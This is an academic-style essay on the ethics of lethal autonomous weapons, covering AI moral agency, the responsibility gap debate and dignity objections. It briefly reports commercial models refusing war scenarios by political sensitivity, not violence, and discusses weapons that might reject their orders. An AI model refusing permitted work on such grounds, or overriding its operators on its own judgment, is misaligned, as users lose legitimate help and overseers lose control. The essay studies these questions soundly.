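Unlike a book, a language model can apply the rules to a new case, explain itself, and recommend something different after working through the considerations. Moral considerations therefore affect what it does, at least in a thin sense. In 2015, Purves and his colleagues thought that acting for a reason requires attitudes, such as beliefs, that a machine cannot have. They mostly had in mind weapons that were good at one narrow task. Their view is still plausible for a drone that compares camera images with a target profile, but it is harder to be confident that it holds for a system that can argue both sides of a case. Jenkins and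 Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack other abilities that human moral decisions need, such as empathy. None of the tests so far could settle whether a model has empathy or understanding, since it might give the same answers without them.

However, the refusals in WARBENCH are a reason for doubt. All three closed commercial models refused situations linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, although the researchers had removed the names. No model refused any situation linked to the former Soviet states, even though those were just as violent. A person refusing on grounds of conscience would respond to the violence, but the models seem to have responded to the topic's political sensitivity, probably because of how their makers had trained them.

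A moral agent can decide against an attack that a lawyer would correctly call legal. Suppose a 12-year-old with a rifle is guarding a bridge for a militia. A military lawyer might correctly advise that the child is a lawful target. A good soldier might still wait for the child to fall asleep, or look for another way across. A programmer could make a weapon do the same by adding a rule against attacking children, and the child would be just as safe. But the programmer, not the weapon, would be showing mercy, and only in the cases the programmer had thought of.

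*Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously, with nobody overseeing its decisions, from one that has autonomy and can reflect on its instructions and disagree with them. Bellaby argues that this leaves armies with a dilemma. A weapon that only acted autonomously would still be an instrument of the people who used it, while one with real autonomy might be a moral agent but could reject its orders, which Bellaby thinks would make it too unpredictable to use.

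Armies already rely on agents who can reject orders, and even require soldiers to disobey orders that are plainly criminal. But commanders know from a lifetime's experience what other people are likely to refuse and why, and they can argue with a reluctant soldier. They would need similar experience with a machine, and a similar ability to argue with it, before they could sensibly trust its conscience. The machine would also have to respond to criticism when it was wrong, which is why The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should be able to understand and respond to human blame.

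If engineers did build a machine that could understand why killing is wrong, using it would raise an objection that does not apply to any existing weapon. The machine might have a claim not to be made to kill, and an army normally needs a justification for sending a moral agent into danger.

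## Who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly?

No weapon in use today is a moral agent, so when one kills somebody wrongfully, either a person is to blame or nobody is. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody would be to blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons, and that armies should therefore not use them.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagined a self-flying aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a pilot had done this, a court could convict the pilot of a war crime. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, restates Sparrow's argument in numbered steps before attacking it. With one step split in two, they run roughly as follows:

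1. An army may fight only in ways that leave somebody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmer responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander responsible for them.
4. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible for them.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
6. So an army may not fight with autonomous weapons.

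The first premise covers lawful deaths as well as wrongful ones. A soldier who shoots an enemy in battle may have done nothing wrong, but others can still ask the soldier why. Sparrow thinks it would "treat our enemy like vermin" to kill people when nobody can answer for their deaths.

Sparrow sees two problems with blaming the programmer. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that risk. Also, if the weapon really chooses for itself, it will do things that no programmer could have predicted. He compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after they grow up and leave home.

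The commander sent the weapon out but did not decide that it should bomb those soldiers. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold officers responsible for machines "whose decisions they did not control".

Nobody can punish the weapon itself, because it cannot suffer. The philosopher Daniel Tigard replies that people can punish a machine in a sense, by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code (reported in Oimann's 2023 survey of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*). But carmakers do much the same when they recall cars with faulty brakes, and nobody thinks that punishes the cars.

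If all three candidates fail, nobody can fairly be held responsible for a serious wrong, and there is a responsibility gap. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, adds two conditions. The harm must come from something that can make decisions but cannot be responsible for them, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The first condition explains why a landslide can kill people without leaving a gap. Himmelreich points out that this condition doesn't exclude animals, which makes him hesitate to call gaps a problem in themselves. When a guard dog bites a child, people usually just look for the person who let it out.

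Oimann distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone is plainly to blame, such as an engineer who programs a weapon to target civilians or an officer who uses one for an unlawful attack. In the hard cases, on which Sparrow's argument depends, the weapon kills wrongfully although nobody intended it or was careless.

### What a commander controls

Himmelreich rejects the third premise. He grants that people are responsible only for what they control, but defines what a commander who launches an out-of-the-loop weapon controls. The commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen in any of them without that order.

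By this test, a commander who orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs one particular column, because in a slightly different situation the weapon would have bombed another column or nothing. But the commander does control whether people in that region are at risk of being bombed, because without the order they would not be.

Himmelreich thinks that controlling the risk is enough for responsibility. He imagines a killer with two captives who switches on a machine that will kill one of them at random. It kills the first captive. The killer had no control over which of them died, but is obviously responsible.

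The killer also had wicked intentions, which a commander may not have. So Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one of the rangers die. The leader is answerable, meaning that others can demand an explanation and perhaps an apology. Whether the leader is also blameworthy depends on the evidence available and on whether the decision was reckless or negligent.

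Suppose that 500 commanders each launch an identical drone with a 1 in 500 chance of killing somebody wrongfully, and one of the drones does. All 500 took the same risk, so if it was reckless they are all to blame, including the 499 whose drones harmed nobody, and if it was reasonable none of them is, though one now has to face a bereaved family. Himmelreich's argument shows that this commander must answer for the decision, but not that anybody deserves punishment. It therefore closes the gap only if the dead are owed no more than an answer.

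Wood (2024) makes the stronger claim that in almost all cases one or more people will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Himmelreich holds commanders responsible for the risk but not for the particular bombing. Others would hold them responsible for both by tracing the bombing back to the launch. We blame drunk drivers in much the same way for crashes they could no longer prevent, because they could have chosen not to drink. But this reasoning works only if the earlier choice was wrong. We don't blame a driver for a crash caused by a first, unforeseeable heart attack, even though the driver could have stayed at home.

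Sparrow can fairly object that nobody denied that commanders control whether to launch. But he had already conceded that if a weapon's autonomy only means that its actions are sometimes unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and "responsibility for the decision to fire remains with the commanding officer". His third premise therefore applies only to a weapon whose choices are its own in some fuller sense.

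That excludes most existing weapons. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow says it is hard to get too worried about a modern anti-tank mine, although in a sense it chooses its target by telling a tank from a tractor. He finds it easier to see something wrong with a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets.

### Tool or agent?

Robillard thinks Sparrow's argument could not apply to any kind of weapon. If an autonomous weapon really is an agent that makes decisions, he argues, it is responsible for them, and it also has rights, or at least interests that people must take into account. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and used it. Robillard believes that no computer program will ever be conscious, so he thinks the responsibility always lies with people.

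One weakness of Robillard's argument is that it assumes anything able to decide can also be blamed. Dogs and small children seem to make decisions without being blameworthy. Himmelreich puts autonomous weapons in the same category, calling them "merely minimal agents" that can form something like beliefs and act on them but can't be responsible for what they do. Sparrow's argument depends on the weapons being agents of this kind, able to make decisions but not to bear blame for them.

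The other weakness is that responsibility may fall on nobody. Robillard says that it falls back on people "with no moral remainder left over", but he also allows that no one is responsible for genuine accidents. He rightly adds that such accidents are not unique to autonomous weapons, but allowing for them gives up the claim that somebody is always responsible. His argument still supports the more modest point that when a weapon is only a tool, we should judge its users as we judge the users of other dangerous tools.

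Robillard also has a practical worry, perhaps a more important one. If engineers and officers hear often enough that a "fully autonomous" weapon leaves a gap in responsibility, they may believe that they are not responsible for what it does, and take less care. He would rather they thought of themselves as doctors and lawyers do, as people in charge of something that can do grave harm.

### Accepting the blame in advance

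Someone could also volunteer to take responsibility. Taddeo and Blanchard, whose proposal Oimann discusses, agree with Sparrow that somebody must take responsibility for the deaths a weapon causes, and that it is unfair to impose this on people who could not have predicted what the weapon would do. They suggest that people who understand the uncertainty can accept responsibility beforehand for whatever happens, hoping that nothing goes wrong. This "moral gambit", as they call it, has to be voluntary, so an army cannot order an officer to take it or make it a duty of a rank.

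They would not let anyone take this gamble with a lethal weapon, because it would risk other people's lives. So they agree with Sparrow about the weapons that worry him most. But they classify weapons by purpose, so a drone meant to destroy an empty lorry counts as non-lethal even though it might kill someone by mistake.

Oimann groups the proposal that an officer formally accept blame for a drone's mistakes with compensation schemes and no-fault liability, and argues that such arrangements can settle who pays but can't satisfy a victim's resentment. This seems right about blame. Signing a form doesn't make the officer guilty of the drone's mistakes, much as offering to go to prison for his son's crime doesn't make a father guilty of it. If using the drone was an unreasonable risk, the officer is to blame for taking it whether or not they signed.

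But the officer's promise still has some value, even if it can't make the officer guilty. It obliges the officer to answer to the victims by explaining what happened and helping to put it right, and an officer who expects to have to keep the promise is likely to read the test report more carefully.

### Sharing it out

Miller would prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons, but he does not rely on Sparrow's argument. He holds politicians and commanders morally responsible for the unjust deaths that result if they use a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

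When Miller says responsibility is shared, he means that it stays with the army's members instead of passing to the army. In his example, a soldier reports a man digging in the ground some distance away. A drone crew studies the video and correctly judges that the man is planting a bomb. Their commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each of them does a different thing toward the same result, which none of them could have achieved alone. Miller says each is individually responsible for the man's death, jointly with the others.

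One person's responsibility does not shrink because more people are involved. Riesen hoped that autonomous weapons would dilute blame by spreading it over many people, but Oimann argues that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide up. If two people poison a well together, each is fully responsible for the deaths.

Joint responsibility has limits, though. The designers of a general-purpose chip do not share an aim with everyone who puts it in a weapon. The Insider reports that Nvidia, which made the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones, denies selling them in Russia and says it cannot track them once resellers have them. On Miller's account, Nvidia would be jointly responsible only if it knew, or should have known, much more than it says it did. It is also unclear what a group shares responsibility for when each member did careful work towards a lawful aim and the weapon still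 killed the wrong people.

For cases like that, Miller proposes redesigning people's jobs. An institution can create new duties and hold people to them. An army might, for example, require a named officer to certify each target profile and withdraw it when the enemy changes its vehicles. If the officer forgot and a drone then hit an ambulance, the officer would be to blame, but would not have been without that duty. New duties close some gaps in responsibility because they change what people ought to have done. They cannot close them all, since a drone may hit an ambulance even when the officer has done the job perfectly.

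### Which replies fit together?

Oimann sorts the positions by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. Himmelreich and Miller could both be right, because the commander's responsibility does not exclude anyone else's. Robillard's view is compatible with both as long as the weapon is a tool, but not with holding the machine itself responsible.

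Taddeo and Blanchard accept Sparrow's first premise, but Simpson and Müller reject it and hold that nobody is to blame for deaths within a permitted error rate. Patrick Taylor Smith, another philosopher in Oimann's survey, says that wars fought by human soldiers already routinely produce deaths for which nobody is accountable. If he is right, Sparrow's first premise would rule out much more than autonomous weapons.

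Some replies to the responsibility gap blame a negligent designer. Oimann objects that this does not answer those who believe in the gap, who mean that nobody can hold a weapon's *users* individually responsible for what it did. With an ordinary rifle, the maker's duty to build it safely is separate from the soldier's duty to aim it properly. Oimann notes that this separation is breaking down, because the designers of autonomous weapons make some of the targeting choices that soldiers used to.

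The narrow definition seems to make it too easy for Sparrow to show that there is a responsibility gap. If a designer recklessly chose a target profile that fits school buses, the families of the dead can blame the designer, whether or not the designer counts as a user, and it would be strange to tell them that there was still a gap.

Part of the disagreement is older than autonomous weapons. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace it to a dispute about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment, matter to responsibility. People who think being responsible means deserving resentment will find responsibility gaps in many cases where people who think it means owing an explanation find none.

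### Command responsibility in law

Military law can already hold officers responsible for killings they did not carry out. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a superior over a subordinate's crimes if the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. A colonel who learns that his troops are shooting prisoners and does nothing can go to prison even though he never gave the order.

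Applying this to a drone is difficult, mainly for these reasons:

- The doctrine presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime. Crimes normally require a guilty state of mind, and a drone has none.
- A court would have to decide what the commander should have known about software that other people wrote and trained. Commanders train their soldiers, but have much less influence on how a weapon learns.
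- A commander cannot prevent an attack by a weapon that nobody can contact, and cannot punish the weapon afterwards.

Oimann warns that stretching the doctrine to cover such cases could mean punishing commanders merely for their position in the hierarchy. The US Army tells its officers that they are "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do", but that is a statement about duty, and a general can be removed from command for something that no court would treat as the general's crime.

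Command responsibility may also be the wrong doctrine, because it covers commanders who fail to control their subordinates, and a drone is a weapon. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander who launched it directly. This works well if the attack was meant to hit civilians. It is much harder after an honest mistake, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. A state may have to pay compensation even when no individual is guilty, but then nobody is held personally accountable.

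### Whom do people blame?

The philosopher John Danaher fears that robots will create what he calls retribution gaps, in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but nobody deserves to be punished. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested people's reactions in the United States, Japan and Germany, using Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans working with it.

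This doesn't show that the weapon deserves blame, since people also get angry at broken printers. The participants also judged a fictional machine, which Sparrow had designed to seem as much like an agent as possible, and they might be less likely to blame a cheap drone that hits a wall. But the result supports Robillard's practical worry. If the public readily blames the machine, a defence ministry has an incentive to describe its weapons as making their own decisions.

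The result is also a problem for anyone who defends Sparrow by appealing to ordinary moral feeling. Many people seem to think that there is a culprit in his case, the machine itself, which almost every philosopher in the debate has ruled out.

### Answering to somebody

Most of these replies look for the right person to hold responsible. In her essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Elke Schwarz asks whom that person must respond to. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and understands it as a relation between people in which everyone affected by an attack counts as a human being, not a data point. She thinks people working on "responsible AI" have concentrated on legal compliance and design requirements and lost sight of this relation.

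The history of a word can't settle what people owe each other, but Schwarz draws attention to the need to answer to the people who were wronged, which the search for a culprit can miss. An army might hold a faultless internal inquiry, demote the right officer, and never tell the victims' families what happened. The inquiry would have closed the gap as Sparrow describes it, but nobody would have answered to the families. An army could also explain itself honestly to the families after an accident for which nobody was to blame.

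Schwarz also wants people to ask, before anything goes wrong, whether their actions are likely to lead to a more violent future. This makes responsibility much broader than blame for a single death. It is reasonable to ask this of a government, but it gives little help to a court deciding whether one lieutenant is to blame.

### Zaporizhzhia, and a lawful mission that goes wrong

If the Ukrainian investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia strike, it left almost no responsibility gap, because people chose to attack a civilian petrol station. Sparrow told Jacobin he was not sure the drone was fully autonomous, since humans had chosen both the station and the kind of object to attack.

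Moffett notes that the three people who died were not the target, but that does not excuse those who launched the drone. An arsonist who sets fire to a shop is to blame if the wind unexpectedly spreads the flames and they kill a neighbour.

Himmelreich's example of a lawful mission is much harder. A commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, but the drone misclassifies soldiers who are trying to surrender and bombs them. Suppose also that the army had tested the drone thoroughly, that the drone had recognised surrendering soldiers in almost every trial, and that the commander had good reason to use it. The replies differ on who is to blame in this case.

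| | Zaporizhzhia | The lawful mission |
|---|---|---|
| Himmelreich | The commander chose to put a civilian site at risk and is to blame | The commander must answer for the risk, but may not be to blame |
| Robillard | People used a tool to attack a civilian site | Possibly a genuine accident |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Nobody needs to accept blame in advance, because the attack was wrong from the start | Launching was already wrong, because nobody may gamble with other people's lives |
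| Miller | Everyone who knowingly took part is jointly responsible | Those who knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unpredictable are jointly responsible |

Somebody would be to blame if the details of the lawful mission were slightly different. If the trials had never included surrendering soldiers, whoever approved the trials would be at fault. If the commander had known that the enemy unit was about to surrender, sending a weapon that nobody could recall would have been reckless. A real gap in responsibility remains only after investigators have ruled out every such failure. The gap is likely to be widest with AI agents that set their own intermediate goals, because it is hardest to say what anyone should have foreseen them doing.

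Autonomous weapons could increase the share of wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame without increasing the number of such deaths. In a hypothetical campaign, soldiers might wrongfully kill 40 people, 30 of them through somebody's cruelty or carelessness. Autonomous weapons in the same campaign might wrongfully kill 15, 5 of them through somebody's carelessness. Nobody is to blame for 10 deaths in either case, but those 10 are a quarter of the wrongful deaths with soldiers and two-thirds with autonomous weapons. Anyone who objects to the larger share has to explain why it would be better for 25 more people to die wrongfully so that somebody was to blame for a greater proportion of the deaths.

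Sparrow could answer that fighting is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so nobody may give up that responsibility to save lives. But this condition would rule out using soldiers too, since they caused 10 deaths for which nobody is to blame. He could say that those soldiers must at least explain what they did. But if an explanation is enough, the commander who launched the drone can also give one.

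The better reason to worry about the gap is that it may make people less careful in future. The figure of 15 deaths depends on testers and commanders staying careful, and they may not if they expect that the machine will be blamed. An army can counter this by recording who approved the target profile, what the tests showed and who ordered the launch. The legal scholar Dan Saxon, cited in Oimann's survey, suggests that the recording systems on autonomous drones could make it easier to establish individual guilt. Oimann replies that tracing the causes of a death does not settle who is morally responsible for it. That is true, but investigators can hardly begin without the record.

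Assigning blame also requires access to the weapon's data. Ukrainian experts could read the unencrypted data in the Zaporizhzhia drones, but neither The Insider nor Meduza names anyone who ordered, programmed or launched the one that killed three people. People are to blame for those deaths, but the victims' families still cannot hold them to account.

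## Is it wrong to be killed by a machine that makes no mistake?

Many people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons attacked only lawful targets and the army using them could name the person responsible for every death. Their objection, called the dignity objection, is that leaving a machine to decide to kill someone wrongs that person, even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot. Campaigns against earlier weapons, such as landmines, were about the harm those weapons did, but the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) explains that this objection is also about the process that leads to the killing.

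People who think it is wrong to be killed by a machine that makes no mistake give several different reasons, which are easier to compare if we apply them to the same four deaths. In each case, the dead are enemy combatants and a commander is accountable for the attack.

- **Mine:** a soldier steps on a mine on a track that only soldiers use.
- **Artillery:** a crew shells a wood where an enemy company is camping. Nobody can see where the shells land, and one of them kills a soldier.
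- **Missile:** a missile flies to a stretch of sea, compares the ships there with the profile of an enemy frigate, and sinks one with its crew.
- **Drone:** a drone flies over a village, picks out a soldier by his uniform and rifle, and kills him.

Anyone who thinks that only the drone strike is wrong needs a reason that doesn't also apply to the other three.

### Does the killer have to understand?

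Christof Heyns (2017), a South African lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, called the new problem "death by algorithm". He argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has thought about the particular case and concluded that force is necessary. Otherwise the targets become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Heyns thought that machines could never understand the importance of life, though he admitted that some people don't either.

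The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that due process includes a right to question a rule and appeal to human understanding. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he also holds that machines can't replace human combatants, because they can't appreciate a person's value or give reasons for what they do. But war offers very little due process even when humans do the killing, since a sniper firing from 800 metres gives the target no chance to question the decision.

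Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, imagines an autonomous weapon whose highest goal is to protect human life. It has no fear or desire for revenge, and it will risk its own destruction to avoid killing. Such a machine would take human life into account more reliably than an exhausted soldier does. Haiden argues that if Heyns would still object to it, the trouble must be its lack of consciousness rather than a lack of thought, because without consciousness it has no experiences and can't appreciate that its target does.

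This makes the objection clearer, but Haiden doesn't think it shows that the victim's dignity has suffered. A machine without feelings obviously can't feel the weight of a killing, but the objector has to explain why the victim is owed an attacker who can.

Koch (2024), in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, argues that a killer should at least be aware of killing a human being, and that a machine makes no distinction between taking a life and shifting a heap of potatoes. He sees nothing wrong in general with a machine acting on a human body, since he thinks most people would let a robot remove their appendix if robots had a better record than surgeons. But an operation is meant to benefit the patient, whereas killing ends the person permanently. Koch admits that his argument rests on an intuition, and doubts that enough people share it to support an international ban.

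The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey (2018) lists among the critics of the dignity argument, doubts that the way a target is selected affects dignity at all. The soldier in the wood and the soldier in the village both die in an explosion that neither saw coming, and it is hard to say what the second lost that the first did not. If anything, a slow death from a badly aimed shell seems less dignified than a quick one from an accurate drone, as Koch also suggests.

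A defender could reply that people don't have to notice a wrong to suffer it. Haiden gives the examples of desecrating a corpse and cheating on a partner who never finds out. These examples show that an unnoticed wrong is possible, but not that a drone strike is one.

Heyns also objected that nobody can appeal to a machine's humanity and ask it to spare them. Haiden replies that a machine could be programmed to hold its fire when people throw down their weapons, and that surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to soldiers who may torture their prisoners. This is a good answer for people who can surrender, but it is less help to someone who wants mercy that no rule entitles them to, because only a person can decide to give that.

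### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat even their enemies as persons. Nagel wrote in 1972 that whatever someone does to another person should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A soldier who shoots at an enemy in battle, but would not shoot a prisoner, recognises that both have claims on him. When an autonomous weapon chooses a target, there seems to be nobody deciding whether that person lives or dies, and so nobody who could recognise those claims.

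Sparrow himself sees a problem with this argument. Unless the weapon is a moral agent, it looks like a tool that a commander uses to kill people, and the relationship that matters is between the commander and the dead. The commander doesn't know who they will be, but neither do people who fire cruise missiles or lay mines. If respect is possible in those cases, it should be possible with an autonomous drone. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* raises a similar difficulty for the idea that a mere means should never decide how to treat persons: as long as people still make the decision to kill, they maintain the relationship that respect requires.

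Sparrow therefore argues that convention can make an act degrading. Societies differ over what counts as mistreating a corpse, but it is still wrong to do what one's own society counts as mistreatment. Koch gives the example of cutting off someone's hair, which is usually harmless but humiliated the women whose heads French crowds shaved after the Second World War. Sparrow takes public hostility to killer robots as evidence that most people already see them as a way of treating human beings like vermin. On this view, a commander who uses one expresses contempt for the enemy, whatever the commander privately feels.

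An act can plausibly be wrong because of what it expresses. Haiden imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. The critic works hard and means well, but the newspaper has still slighted the pianist. Yet the pianist may be delighted if the critic is widely read and the review helps the pianist's career. A drone strike could be just as ambiguous. It may express indifference to the soldier it kills, but choosing a drone because it never shoots the wounded also expresses some care for the enemy.

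Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves make this point in their response, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argue that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They think sending autonomous weapons is consistent with respect if an army could permissibly send soldiers instead and the weapons would kill fewer civilians.

Conventions also change. If people got used to autonomous drones, as they have to cruise missiles, on Sparrow's account the drones would stop being disrespectful, even though the deaths would be no different. Sparrow concedes that his case is much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but thinks it is enough to justify working for a treaty.

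### What soldiers agree to

Jenkins and Purves later developed an objection of their own with Skerker. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they ask why soldiers who kill each other in battle don't wrong each other, and conclude that the answer doesn't extend to machines.

The argument begins with the duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. A tourist who has to obey a foreign police officer is not wronged, because the officer could not protect anyone if visitors kept a right to ignore the police. Similarly, soldiers could not protect their own people if enemy soldiers kept a full right not to be attacked. So we can think of each soldier as giving up that right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and gaining permission to attack them in return. A soldier accepts these terms by taking on the role, without signing an agreement.

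People can give permission to attack them only to someone who is capable of having duties. Such a person must understand how moral rules differ from the rules of a game, not just obey them, and must grasp what another person's life is worth to that person. Skerker and colleagues think this grasp depends on valuing one's own life and knowing that it will end. No machine can do this, so no soldier can give a machine permission to attack. The commander can't pass the permission on to a machine either, just as an accountant who is allowed to read a client's financial papers may not send them to another firm. On this account, every human target of an autonomous weapon is illegitimate, however accurate the weapon is. An army of trained dogs or children would wrong its enemies for the same reason.

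The obvious reply is that the soldier has given permission to the enemy commander, who is using a weapon. Skerker and colleagues accept this for guns and long-range missiles, because the person firing them does the targeting, and even for autonomous weapons too crude to follow the rules of war. They object to a sophisticated machine that follows those rules at least as well as soldiers do. They explain that such a machine could outperform soldiers by misidentifying fewer objects and reacting faster, without being any better at moral judgement or becoming a moral agent.

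This has the strange result that an army can break the agreement by using a drone that enemy soldiers would certainly rather face. Suppose the army has a simple drone that attacks anything shaped like a soldier, and replaces it with one that recognises surrender and spares the wounded. The simple drone counts as a tool, so killing a lawful target with it does not break the agreement. Killing the same target with the better drone does, because that drone is sophisticated enough to target people by itself.

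The agreement fits some wars better than others. Skerker and colleagues apply their account to volunteers and set aside conscripts, whose case needs a more complicated argument. The agreement also assumes that each side can get something from the other. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) argues that these weapons will do most harm to people with little means of making their own or defending themselves. If one army sends only machines, its enemies have nobody in front of them to attack. That is a real complaint about reciprocity, though it applies equally to remotely piloted drones.

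### Killing by category

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz are more concerned with how an army organises thousands of deaths than with any single one. Their paper *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons reproduce features of the systematic killing in some of the worst episodes in history. According to a summary from Utrecht University, the comparisons include the way the Nazis classified human beings. Renic and Schwarz think the process dehumanises both killers and victims. Those who run it lose their sense of responsibility as killing becomes routine, while software turns the victims into something "statistically determined, processed, and rendered actionable".

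*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) extends this argument with the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. He argued that routine is one cause, because when a killing consists of many small technical steps, nobody reaches a point where they have to ask whether it is right.

Armies have to classify people if they are to spare anyone. Soldiers wear uniforms partly so that their enemies can tell them from civilians. The Nazis' categories were monstrous because they marked people for death over their ancestry. Skerker and colleagues point out that for Nagel the important thing is to target people for something they chose to do, such as becoming a combatant. A good enough machine could do this. Koch adds that other military systems also reduce people to data points, and that armies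 that have used them successfully are unlikely to agree that they were wrong to do so.

Routine killing does not require autonomy either. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* cites a report on Project Maven, an American military targeting programme, in which a person could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Although a person approves each target, Renic and Schwarz have as much reason to worry about this as about a drone.

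Their argument is most convincing as a prediction. A government that can find and kill everyone in a category may be tempted to widen the category, from soldiers to the people who feed them. Haiden calls a similar worry raised by Heyns speculative, and suggests that governments could count every death and make leaders justify their decisions. The historical record gives more reason for concern than Haiden allows. But people killed under a wider category would not be lawful targets, so the prediction does not explain what is wrong with killing a lawful target.

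### Heller and the ideal soldier

Heller thinks that nearly all these objections rest on a flattering picture of human beings. He sums up the critics as claiming that only humans can be moral, suffer, take risks or kill with dignity. Real soldiers are tired, biased and often cruel, and they often fight without reflecting on the value of a particular life. In "reconnaissance by fire", for example, soldiers shoot into places where the enemy may be hiding, without knowing who is there. Navies have long had weapons such as the CAPTOR, a mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. Heller also denies that a machine decides anything in the human sense. People determine what kinds of target it attacks, so he regards it as an instrument of their will.

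Schwarz and Renic deny that critics need any faith in human goodness. They add in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that few critics, if any, think a killer must risk his own life. They object to the loss of a human role. A soldier who fires into a hedge without knowing who is behind it still understands what it means to kill someone, and can take responsibility for it. They also think the CAPTOR is a poor comparison, because newer systems identify targets by a much broader set of parameters.

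Heller's example of reconnaissance by fire is still a problem for them. The soldier's understanding helps the man behind the hedge only if it might lead the soldier to act differently, and in this tactic it seldom does. If the soldier's capacity to understand is enough even when he doesn't use it, it is unclear why the same capacity in the commander who launches a drone is not enough.

Heller's other main charge is that principled objections would forbid autonomous weapons even if the weapons reduced suffering and civilian deaths. Schwarz and Renic respond mostly by doubting that they would. They note that Heller supports his optimism about machine vision with a company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, and with a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Those are good reasons to doubt that current weapons are so accurate,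 but they leave open whether a weapon that accurate would be acceptable. The journal's symposium ended with Heller's essay *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

### The same four deaths

The table shows whether each version of the objection would make the four killings wrong. The demand for understanding has two rows because it can be strict or lenient.

| | Mine | Artillery | Missile among ships | Drone among people |
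|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody must weigh this particular death | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Somebody must understand that people will die | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| The killing must not express contempt, by common convention | Doubtful | Permitted | Probably permitted | Wrong |
| Soldiers give permission only to other moral agents | Permitted | Permitted | Wrong if the missile is sophisticated | Wrong if the drone is sophisticated |
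| Machines must not sort people into those to kill and those to spare | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Wrong |

Heyns's demand that somebody consider each case would rule out too much. The artillery crew never thinks about the soldier its shell kills, and few critics of autonomous weapons want to ban artillery. If somebody only had to understand in general that people will die, the drone would be allowed too, since its commander understands that. A defender of the demand could require something in between, that a person decide to attack this place at this moment. The artillery crew does so, while the people who use the mine, the missile and the drone do not. But this standard would rule out the missile along with the drone, although the ICRC and most campaigners are much less worried about weapons that attack ships.

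Appealing to convention produces roughly the answers that many people expect, but only because those answers come from what people already feel. It gives no reason why someone who feels differently is mistaken. Under the agreement between soldiers, whether a weapon is acceptable depends on how sophisticated it is. Sailors are combatants too, so they have the same complaint about a sophisticated missile as the soldier in the village has about a sophisticated drone.

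The objection to sorting people is the only one that applies to the drone alone. A mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, and the missile sorts ships rather than people.

### Aiming at people and aiming at objects

The ICRC would rule out autonomous weapons that target people, partly on ethical grounds. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) and Owuamanam also argue for prohibiting them, and Owuamanam would strictly limit other autonomous weapons. In its 2018 report, the ICRC says that concerns about dignity are most acute for weapons that target people, but it acknowledges that attacks on vehicles, ships and buildings also kill the people inside.

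The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects such as ships faces a serious difficulty. A drone that shoots a soldier kills one person, while a missile that sinks a frigate may kill 150 sailors. If dying by a machine's choice is an indignity, each of those sailors suffers it too. Concern for dignity would more naturally separate targets with people in them from targets without, such as incoming missiles or uncrewed aircraft, to which no version of the dignity objection applies.

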